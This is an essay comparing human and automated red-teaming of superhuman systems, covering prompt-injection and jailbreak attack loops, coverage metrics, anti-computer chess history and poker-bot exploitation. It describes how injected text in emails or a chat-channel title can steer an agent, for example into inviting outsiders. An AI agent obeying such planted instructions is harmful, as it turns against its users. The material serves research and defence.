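# Human creativity and intuition in red-teaming superhuman AI systems

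## Red-teaming, exploits and coverage

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. The term comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy, and it was used in computer security long before AI. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Many people now use the word for AI testing of any kind. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, object to this in *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*. They argue that red-teaming is one phase of a wider search for weaknesses, and that a law requiring it without defining it could be read in almost any way.

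Practitioners disagree about how much of red-teaming machines can do. The chip maker NVIDIA describes red-teaming language models as playful, limit-seeking and manual, and says the automated parts are often most useful for giving people ideas. Google DeepMind (2025) called manual search slow and inefficient, and built a system to probe its Gemini models automatically. In automated red-teaming, a program or AI model proposes and refines the attacks. Either approach can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves very little.

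### Strong on average, weak in places

A superhuman system beats the best people at its task under normal conditions. Its win rate or rating is an average over the opponents and positions it usually meets, but an attacker looks for the one position it handles worst. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treated resistance to attack as a measure of progress separate from performance. By then, machines had already caught up with people at Go and chess.

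The clearest case comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats any amateur who plays it normally. The program plays Go badly, but in a way that leads KataGo into serious blunders.

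Go programs must have weak spots of some kind, because Go has around 10^172 possible states and nobody can compute the best move in all of them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues point out that such training tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, so the remaining ones may be very hard to find. Stronger programs still have weaknesses. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers beat all three. An exploit is an input or strategy that reliably makes a system fail.

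Anyone who can put text in front of a language model can act as its opponent. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or mailbox) obeys that text instead of its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attack defeats the intentions of the model's designer or those of its user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly. It calls the planted kind "indirect" and also counts "direct" injections, where the user's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

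### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues find that most attacks that adapt to their target follow the same four-step loop, whether a person or a program runs it. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores them by sending them to the target and judging how close each came to succeeding, selects the best, and updates whatever will shape the next round. Each attempt sent to the target is called a query, and an attacker's budget is usually measured in queries. The grader is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded.

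A tester might want an assistant's summary of a user's email to say that the user has won a car. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of a random, harmless goal.

A person might begin with an email whose last line bluntly orders the assistant to announce the prize. The assistant summarises the email and remarks that it contains a strange instruction. The attempt has failed, but the tester has learned that the assistant treated the line as out of place. The tester then rewrites the email as a notice about a prize draw, and the new summary mentions a draw but no car. Since this is closer to the goal, the tester drops the blunt version and works on the wording of the notice. They may also form a general idea, such as that this assistant accepts whatever looks like the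 normal content of a document, and try it on the next target.

A search program can go through the same steps on the same email. One language model receives a few earlier attempts, with comments on each, and writes twenty new ones. The program sends them all to the assistant. A second model reads the resulting summaries and gives each a score and a short comment, such as "two out of ten, no prize mentioned" or "six out of ten, mentions a draw but no car". The program stores the best attempts in a database and takes examples from it for the next round. The program's only information about the assistant comes from those scores and comments, but it can repeat the round all night.

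### The families of automated attack

Automated attackers differ mostly in how they propose attacks and update their approach, and in how much access to the target model they need. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text the model produces.

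Gradient-based attacks need white-box access. A gradient shows how small changes in the input would shift the output, and the attack uses it to pick token swaps that make the unwanted answer more likely. This works very well on images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. It is slow and unreliable on text, which can only change a whole token at a time. The standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a 20-token suffix.

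Evolutionary or model-guided search edits the text directly. It may mutate and recombine earlier attempts, or prompt a language model for variants, as in the email example. It requires only the target's replies, although output scores help when available. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one search attack that uses the target's probability scores and another that uses only its text.

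Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. An attacker model writes attempts and is rewarded when one works, and training adjusts its weights so that it writes more like the rewarded attempts. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes each round as generate, score, select, train and reload, which is nearly the same loop with a training run as its update step. The target's replies can again be enough information, but the attacker needs a great many of them and the computing power to learn from them. Developers can also give their own attackers a combination of information that few outsiders would have. OpenAI's GPT-Red, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, usually sees the user's latest message and the file or tool response where its text will go, and often gets the target's token probabilities as well.

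### Three jobs for creativity and intuition

People who defend human testers tend to credit them with "creativity and intuition". In red-teaming, that phrase covers at least three jobs: proposing new kinds of attack, sensing which attempts are promising, and deciding which failures to look for. A program might be able to take over one of these jobs and be useless at another.

A search that works by small edits has difficulty finding new kinds of attack because it tends to stay close to where it began. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measured this on prompt injections in *AutoPI*. When their program only reworked one ready-made injection, 99% of its successes kept a technique from the original. To broaden the search, they gave the program a catalogue of 132 sub-techniques and had it write an injection for each. This worked, but the variety came from the catalogue, which they had written beforehand.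 Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Beutel and colleagues note that it can lead an attacker to keep repeating nearly the same successful attack, which is known as mode collapse.

Sensing which attempt is promising belongs to the score and select steps. Nearly every attempt on a well-defended system fails, and a yes-or-no result cannot rank the failures. The tester in the email example saw that a summary mentioning a draw was better than one reporting a strange instruction. Programs now use a model to make this judgement from the transcript. In *AutoPI*, the judge model identifies how an attempt failed, for example that the target flagged the text as out of place, and leaves the remedy to the model that writes the attacks. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the target itself criticises the failed attack from inside its own session, and a separate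 attacker writes the next one. If the title is right, judging attempts and inventing them are different skills, and evidence that a machine can judge attempts is only weak evidence that it can invent them.

The choice of which failures to look for comes before the loop starts, because an attempt can't be scored without a goal. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, observe that most automated methods refine attacks for goals and settings that someone has fixed in advance. Programs can also make some of these choices. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write long lists of goals from a couple of examples. *ASPIRE*, a Google system, examines an agent's tools and the data it can change, works out what could go wrong, and tests for it. In one test it hid its instructions in the title of a chat channel that had no messages, and the agent invited outsiders into the workspace. But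 every candidate it generates is a prompt injection, because its designers set it to look for those. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say red-teaming also finds "unknown unknowns", failures that were on nobody's list. These discoveries can't be counted in a success rate, because success has to be defined from the start.

### Success rates and coverage

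The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of p = 1% and K = 392, where the ASR is 1% by the first definition and 98% by the second.

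Grading errors distort the figure further. In another of their examples, two systems are equally weak, with a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader errs in different directions on the two systems.

Even a perfectly measured ASR doesn't show how many distinct weaknesses a system has. Coverage is the share of those weaknesses that testing has found. Suppose an agent has twenty weaknesses and two testers make 100 attempts each. One succeeds 90 times, always through the same weakness, for an ASR of 90% and coverage of 5%. The other succeeds 10 times, each time through a different weakness, for an ASR of 10% and coverage of 50%. If the developers fix every weakness reported to them, nineteen remain after the first tester's report and ten after the second's.

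Real attackers show the same pattern, but less strongly. Damianakis and Psounis gave two versions of their program up to 529 attempts per scenario against the same model, and He and colleagues ran the two halves of *ASPIRE* separately.

| Attacker | ASR | Distinct finds |
|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis: rework one strong injection | 67.0% of scenarios | 20 of 34 techniques |
| Damianakis and Psounis: go through the catalogue, then refine | 42.9% of scenarios | 31 of 34 techniques |
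| He and colleagues: exploit only | 45.5% of tests | 24 vulnerabilities |
| He and colleagues: explore only | 40.0% of tests | 81 vulnerabilities |

This is only a tendency. *ASPIRE* reached a higher ASR (52.4%) and found more vulnerabilities (96) with both halves running together than with either half alone. Varied attempts also add to coverage only when they work. In *OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, one method with widely differing prompts succeeds only 11.0% of the time, while another with rather uniform prompts has an ASR of 97.5%.

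Coverage matters for security because an attacker needs only one working technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind figures in which a general adaptive attacker, with 150 attempts per scenario, failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to a single technique, text made to look like a new turn in the conversation, it failed in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used this technique, but apparently did not make full use of it.

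Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a system's failures, though there are ways to estimate how many remain unseen. Damianakis and Psounis measure it as a share of the 34 techniques in their catalogue, and acknowledge that this number will grow. He et al. instead count distinct combinations of consequence, method and place of injection. With a fixed list, a tester who invents a 35th technique gets no credit for it until somebody extends the list, so the measure leaves out the contribution that people are supposed to make.

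The question is when a human tester finds a failure that automated search would not find at the same cost. It has to be a different failure, because a ninety-first success through a known hole adds nothing. The cost has to be the same because an unlimited search would eventually find almost any attack. The number of queries is a poor measure of cost. On the same hardware, one attempt by *AutoPI* takes about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time and one by a rival program, PIMiner, takes about 14, while a person's attempt takes minutes of paid attention. The best-known comparisons do not settle the question because their headline results are success rates. Nasr and colleagues found people ahead of automated search in 2025, and Wallace and colleagues found a trained attacker ahead of people in 2026.

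## Chess: how people steered engines into positions they misjudged, 1997 to today

Chess players were looking for weak spots in machines long before language models existed. In anti-computer chess, a player steers the game towards positions that engines evaluate badly, even if those positions would be a poor choice against a person. Players based their theory of which positions to aim for on how the engines of the 1990s chose moves.

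### Search to a limit, then a number

A classical engine builds a tree of possible moves and replies, stopping at some depth counted in half-moves (one move by one player). At the end of each line, it scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up material (the pieces each side has left) and rough signs of advantage such as control of the centre, king safety and pawn structure. The engine then works back through the tree, picking the move that scores best for whichever side is to move, and plays the first move of the resulting line. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed IBM's Deep Blue, credit its success partly to a complex evaluation function and partly to search extensions, which follow some lines further than others.

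The formula has to stand in for everything after the last half-move searched, and the engine can't react to a threat beyond that point, a limitation called the horizon effect. Suppose an engine playing Black searches 20 half-moves deep and counts only material, in pawns. White needs 30 half-moves to walk its king across the board, win a blocked pawn and promote a pawn of its own to a queen. Black can either take an undefended pawn far away or bring its king back to defend. Taking the pawn leaves Black one pawn ahead at the end of every line searched, a score of +1, while defending keeps material level, a score of 0. So the engine takes the pawn. Ten half-moves later, the search reaches the new queen and the score drops from +1 to about −8. By then Black has spent five moves elsewhere and its king can't get back in time.

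Searching deeper takes much more computation. Even if each extra half-move only doubled the work, seeing the whole plan at the start would take 2^10, or 1,024, times as long, turning a three-minute search into one of 51 hours. A person can skip most of this work by noticing that nothing in the position can stop the king.

Closed positions, in which the pawns block each other, make the problem worse. Few captures happen within the horizon, so most lines end with the same material and the engine's choice of move depends on the small terms in the formula. The extreme case is a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break despite its extra material. The formula still counts that material, and a game is drawn after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, so an engine that looks 20 or even 60 half-moves ahead may calculate a large advantage at the end of every line.

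In short tactical fights, by contrast, setting a trap for a classical engine almost never works, because everything that matters happens within its search horizon.

### Kasparov against an unknown machine

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, but he knew much less about the version he met in the 1997 rematch. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that outsiders knew only that IBM had remade its chess chip and that grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge since August 1996. IBM did not let Kasparov see the machine's recent games, while its own team could study hundreds of his.

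Kasparov therefore prepared for classical engines in general. In game 1 he chose an opening that kept the two sides' pieces apart and avoided complications, according to The Independent's *Chess* column, and he won. For game 2 he picked a line he expected the machine's opening database to lack, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*. Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, outplayed him. He resigned on move 45, and people following the game online then found a move that would have forced a draw, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In game 4, which was drawn, he kept to his anti-computer openings and built a barricade of pawns in the centre, grandmaster John Nunn noted. He lost the sixth game and the match, 3½–2½.

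Kasparov's one win in six games is weak support for anti-computer chess, though the conditions also put him at a disadvantage. The rules let IBM's developers change the program between games, and they did so to fix weaknesses the games had exposed. Kasparov also gave up some of his own strength by playing this way, and later wrote that "while I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess."

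### Kramnik with a copy to practise on

Vladimir Kramnik, the next champion, had far better information when he played the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The programmers froze its code before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. In red-teaming terms, he could query the target as often as he had time to.

Kramnik exchanged queens in his wins, although grandmaster Karsten Mueller had predicted before the first game that he would aim for closed positions. ChessBase, the company that made Fritz, reported in *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) that the program came out of the opening of game 3 with a good position. Kramnik then thought for more than 30 minutes over his 18th move, and the exchanges that followed left a rigid pawn structure without queens. He said afterwards that he knew after Fritz's 19th move that he was winning.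 The win took 30 more precise moves, so he had judged the outcome about 60 half-moves ahead.

Kramnik's wins in games 2 and 3 suggest that the usual advice to keep pieces on the board was incomplete. Every exchange does leave fewer moves to examine, which lets the engine search deeper. But exchanging queens also removed much of the short-term tactics that the engine handled best, and an endgame plan could still extend further than the engine could search.

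Fritz's team could choose the program's openings, and after two rest days during the match they countered by picking ones that kept the queens on the board. This changed which positions Fritz reached but not how it evaluated them. Kramnik lost game 5 after a blunder.

In game 6 Kramnik abandoned the method. On move 19 he gave up a knight to drag the black king into the open, which led to the kind of fight that suits an engine. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) explains that his intended winning line failed to a single bishop move, which Fritz had found many moves earlier. He resigned on move 34. ChessBase (2002) reported that the journalist Mig Greengard spent the next day looking for a draw in the final position, and the company's closing report accepted that Kramnik could have defended it. In game 7 he reached another typical anti-computer position but had to fight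 for a draw. The match ended 4–4, with two wins each.

In 2006 Kramnik met a newer Deep Fritz in Bonn, again with a copy to study beforehand. He steered the first five games into slow positional play, drawing four and losing the other when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he chose a sharper opening and lost again, so the machine won the match 4–2. By then he could usually draw with the slow positional method, but he did not win a game with it.

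### Nakamura's 271 moves

In the most extreme win, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a 2008 blitz game. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Sam Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how Nakamura invited the engine to gain space until the pawns had locked completely. He then gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka was ahead in material but could not break through.

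Nakamura exploited Rybka's tendency to overvalue rooks in closed positions and to avoid a draw when it evaluated its own position as better. An engine that scores its position at +2 and a draw at 0 prefers any pawn move that keeps the score above 0 to a draw under the 50-move rule. As the 50-move limit approached, Rybka made a serious mistake by opening the position with a pawn move. Short of time, it then missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271.

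Copeland remembers several masters playing Rybka on the same chess server and learning by trial and error how to draw. They could do this because it repeated its strategic mistakes from game to game. The masters were carrying out the loop of propose, score, select and update by hand. The clock also helped, since 271 moves in three minutes leaves less than 0.7 seconds for each. One famous win among many attempts is little evidence of how often the method worked.

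### Why the method faded

The last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions dates from November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Faster hardware explains only a small part of why people stopped winning. Deep Fritz examined about 3.5 million positions a second in 2002, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and about 8 million in 2006. If each extra half-move doubles the work, that speedup adds little more than one half-move to the search. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone performed at grandmaster level in a tournament while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Most of the progress must have come from choosing better which lines to search and from scoring positions more accurately.

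Neural networks then changed the meaning of an engine's score. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program, learned by playing itself, and its network scores a position by predicting the final result of the game. If a pawn structure tends to lose 60 half-moves later, the network can give it a low score before any search reaches the loss. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all modern engines have followed AlphaZero in this. But such a network learns from the positions in its training games, and some fortresses rarely appear in them.

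### What engines still misjudge

The best-known example is a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an advantage of about 29 pawns by the usual count. But the locked pawns trap Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, as long as White doesn't take a rook and free the trapped pieces.

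Zahavy and colleagues tried variations of this position on a web version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, running below full strength. It evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two, a change that makes no difference to a person who understands the position. They also built a set of 53 fortresses, blocked positions and Penrose variations. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 evaluated 57% of these correctly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, also misjudges fortresses. In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested it on fortresses he had altered by adding or removing pieces, and its best network failed on some even after a million steps of search. Positions that engines misjudge in this way are becoming rarer as engines improve.

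An engine can misjudge a position without getting a worse result. If it plays Black in the Penrose position and scores it as winning, it will still draw, because no player could do better with those pieces. The error harms the result only when it changes the engine's moves, so that it heads for a fortress when it could have won, or wrecks its own position to escape a draw, as Rybka did. People make harmful misjudgements too. Kasparov in 1997 and Kramnik in 2002 each resigned a game that analysts thought could have been drawn.

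Against newer engines, players exploiting these weaknesses have mostly managed only draws. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura drew against Mittens, a bot on Chess.com, using his blocking tactics. People have won odds games, in which the engine starts with fewer pieces. David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020 when it played without one knight. With a handicap of only two pawns, Komodo beat Nakamura that year with five wins and three draws. These matches show how large a head start a person needs, but they don't expose a blind spot, because the engine's evaluation accounts for the missing material.

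### Programs that look for contradictions

When a superhuman engine is tested automatically, it is unclear who can say what the right evaluation is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid this problem by looking for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine scores them differently, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows which. These checks require no games, unlike an adversarial policy, which is a program trained to beat one particular opponent.

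Three of the four checks on Leela used 400,000 positions from master games, and the fourth used 200,000 random positions without pawns. Scores run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change that should not affect the value | Scores differ by over 0.05 | Scores differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
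| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because White could force mate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only three to seven.

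Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines boards and keeps those with the biggest contradictions. Each method examined 50,000 boards. Random sampling found differences above 0.75 on about five boards (0.01%), while the genetic algorithm found them on 40 to 100 (0.08% to 0.2%). However, the genetic algorithm found fewer small contradictions.

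Players probably wouldn't have found most of these failures, because they don't rotate the board during a game and couldn't compare hundreds of thousands of pairs of positions by hand. But the checks can't catch errors that an engine makes consistently. If an engine counts Black's extra pieces in the Penrose position as a winning advantage, it will do the same after the colours are swapped, and the position will pass the check. Engines misjudge fortresses in this way, and people found those errors by understanding why the extra pieces were useless.

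### A team of different AlphaZeros

Zahavy and colleagues asked whether variety among engines could make up for such blind spots. They trained one network to play as ten players, using an extra input to select the player. Each player's reward is λ × (game result) + (1 − λ) × (difference bonus). A player gets the bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate, and the bonus disappears once the difference reaches a set size. One player has λ = 1, so its reward depends only on the game result.

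On each puzzle, the ten players search separately, and a rule picks one answer based on their search results. The table compares the team with Stockfish 15 and an ordinary AlphaZero on four sets of puzzles. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players got it right.

| Puzzle set | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Team, chosen answer | Team, any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (long puzzles made to fool engines) | 51% | 30% | 42% | 53% |
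| Penrose and fortresses | 57% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Hard Talkchess (collected by computer-chess enthusiasts) | 88% | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| Lichess (hard puzzles from an online database) | over 99% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

Often a player on the team found the right answer, but the selection rule didn't pick it. On the Challenge set, the chosen answers were no better than those of the player that only tried to win. Here too, proposing ideas and judging which were promising were separate abilities. Variety also helped in ordinary games. When the experimenters picked the player that had done best in each opening, the team was 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero.

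The team solved puzzles from the Challenge and Penrose sets, which people had composed or collected. An AlphaZero trained with a faster setup, which produces weaker players, solved 4% of the Penrose set. Zahavy and colleagues then let it start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96%. When they held back some variations of positions it had trained on, it solved 88% of those variations. When they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. AlphaZero could learn these fortresses through trial and error, but it is unlikely to have reached such positions in its own games, so the starting positions had to come from people who set out to fool engines.

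## Poker and video games: human probing against computed exploits, 2015–2019

The consistency checks on chess engines could show that an engine had made an error, but not how much the error would hurt its results. In two-player poker, the weakness of any strategy has an exact measure, which is the most an opponent could win from it on average. In 2016 researchers found a way to calculate part of that amount, with little computation, for some of the strongest bots. This makes it possible to compare what professionals won at the table with what the calculation showed could be won from bots of similar design.

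### Best response and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy gives the probability of every action in every situation. Write u(τ, σ) for the average amount per game that strategy τ wins from strategy σ. The best response to σ is the τ that makes this amount as large as possible. The exploitability of σ is how far that amount exceeds v, the value of the game, which is what the same player would average if both sides played perfectly:

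exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v

The game value v is zero in rock-paper-scissors, and also in poker as long as the players keep swapping seats. In both games, a strategy with zero exploitability never loses on average against any opponent.

Suppose a bot plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and a win scores 1 point and a loss −1. Always playing paper wins 40% of the games, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 points per game. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. Paper is the best response, and the bot's exploitability is 0.1. Anyone who can read the bot's probabilities can work this out in seconds.

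A person who sees only the results has to distinguish this edge from luck. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.83 points, so the average over n games has a standard error of 0.83/√n. After roughly 280 games, the standard error falls to 0.05, half the size of the edge. The expected gain is then two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, but a player with slightly bad luck would still fall short of it.

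Poker results are far noisier. The professional matches described here were all in heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and in each of four rounds a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. A hand is one deal played to its end. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of 1,000 for the big blind and 500 for the small one. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin.

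*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a match of 44,852 hands between its bot and 33 professionals, in which the 95% margin of error on the result was ±220 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. That implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. At that variance, a player with an edge of 50 mbb per hand would need about 900,000 hands to detect it at two standard errors.

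### Claudico and the unusual bet sizes

The first match between professionals and a no-limit bot took place in a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Four leading specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, each played 20,000 hands against Claudico, a bot from Carnegie Mellon University. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards to two professionals with the seats reversed. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), a designer's account of the match, puts the professionals' winnings at 91.6 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that this result was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, although each professional had played for dozens of hours.

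Eighty thousand hands barely settled which side was better, so the professionals could hardly tell from the score which of their ideas were working. They learned more from individual hands, because some of Claudico's mistakes were obvious.

The mistakes came from the way its designers had made the game small enough to solve. The full game has about 10^165 positions. The designers grouped similar cards together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and calculated a nearly unexploitable strategy for this smaller game. During play, the bot translated each real bet into a size it knew. If an opponent bet x times the pot, and the nearest known sizes were A and B, the bot treated the bet as A with probability

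(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. For a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. If the nearest known sizes are 0 (no bet) and 0.25, the formula gives one sixth. So one time in six, Claudico responded as if its opponent had not bet at all.

After such a translation, the pot in Claudico's calculations no longer matched the pot on the table. In one hand, it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but folded because it was using a strategy calculated for about 7,000. It needed a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and had a 33% chance against the cards its opponent held. According to Ganzfried, Polk considered this mismatch Claudico's biggest weakness. Opponents who know about such errors can provoke them by choosing unusual bet sizes.

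Experts also objected to some of Claudico's bluffs. In one hand it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with very weak cards. Such a bluff works better when the bettor holds a card the opponent would need for a very strong hand, but Claudico's card groups captured little of that difference. Polk and the designers agreed that this was a weakness, and the designers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim said afterwards that the professionals had analysed those bets and found that Claudico was profiting from them. The objection was sound in theory, but unless that profit was luck, it had led the designers to remove profitable bets.

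### Libratus and the overnight repairs

Les and Kim returned in January 2017 with Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou to play Libratus, a new bot from Carnegie Mellon. This time the professionals lost by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm calculate a p-value of 0.0002 for that result, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The university gave the players records of each day's hands, which they searched every night for something to try. After the sixth day they had almost caught up. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) says they then planned to re-raise every hand. Les said they had reason to believe that a particular re-raise size would work well against the bot. They lost heavily, which Les and Kim blamed partly on bad luck.

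The players had trouble telling whether they were losing because of bad luck or a bad plan. Online professionals normally use software that counts how often an opponent folds or raises. These counts are much less noisy than winnings, and about 400 observations of the same situation are enough to distinguish a bot that folds 55% of the time from one that folds 50%. The players did not have this software while playing, and without the numbers, McAulay told Engadget, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". They would carry on with a plan until they could check the hands that evening, which he said cost them a lot of money.

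Meanwhile, Libratus was updated overnight. After each day's play, a program picked three bet sizes, favoring those that the professionals had used most in the first betting round and that were furthest from sizes the bot already knew. A supercomputer calculated responses to them, and Libratus added those that were ready by morning to its strategy. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm called this patching the top three holes that the professionals had found. But the method, as Brown and Sandholm describe it, did not take into account whether the bets had won chips. The professionals' bets therefore guided the program's calculations even when their ideas were wrong.

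In the later betting rounds, Libratus mostly lacked the weakness that Polk had seen in Claudico. It calculated a new response to an unexpected bet during the hand instead of translating the bet into a familiar size. In a small test version of poker, this reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119 mbb. Libratus also randomly changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% between hands, so its opponents had to keep adapting.

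Kim told the reporter Aupperlee, in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, that whenever the four players thought they had found a weakness, either it wasn't real or the bot had fixed it by the next day. They often couldn't tell which. The four played about 6,000 hands a day, enough to reveal an edge of several hundred milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand but nothing smaller. Kramnik had practised for months against a frozen copy of Deep Fritz, whereas these players had one day before the bot changed.

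### Calculating the exploit

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, gave an automated opponent information that the professionals lacked. Their method, local best response (LBR), can read how likely the bot is to take each action with each hand. LBR starts by treating every two-card hand the bot could hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the bot would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the bot raises 90% of the time with each strong hand and 10% of the time with each weak one, an opening raise makes each strong hand nine times as likely as each weak one.

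LBR then works out the value of each bet it could make, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. When there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of size a gains on average

F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + a) − (1 − W) × a]

where F is the chance that the bot folds and W is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and LBR considers betting another 10 with weak cards. If the bot folds 60% of the time and LBR wins 20% of the remaining hands, the bet gains 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 big blinds. If checking would win the pot 30% of the time, it would gain only 3, so LBR bluffs.

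LBR plays legal poker, so a bot's exploitability is at least LBR's average winnings. Lisý and Bowling tested bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition over 100,000 hands each. These bots grouped cards and translated bets much as Claudico did. The table gives their losses in mbb per hand when LBR had 56 betting options.

| Strategy | LBR bets from the first round | LBR only checks or calls until the third round |
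|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Fold every hand | 750 | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, losing less than 20 mbb per hand on average to the bots ahead of them. Against LBR, each lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

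The largest losses appeared only because Lisý and Bowling made LBR delay betting. Otherwise, it bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, which often makes the bot fold while the pot is still small. Without the delay, LBR's results would have made both versions of Hyperborean look better than folding every hand. LBR did the calculations automatically, but people had to notice that betting too early limited its winnings.

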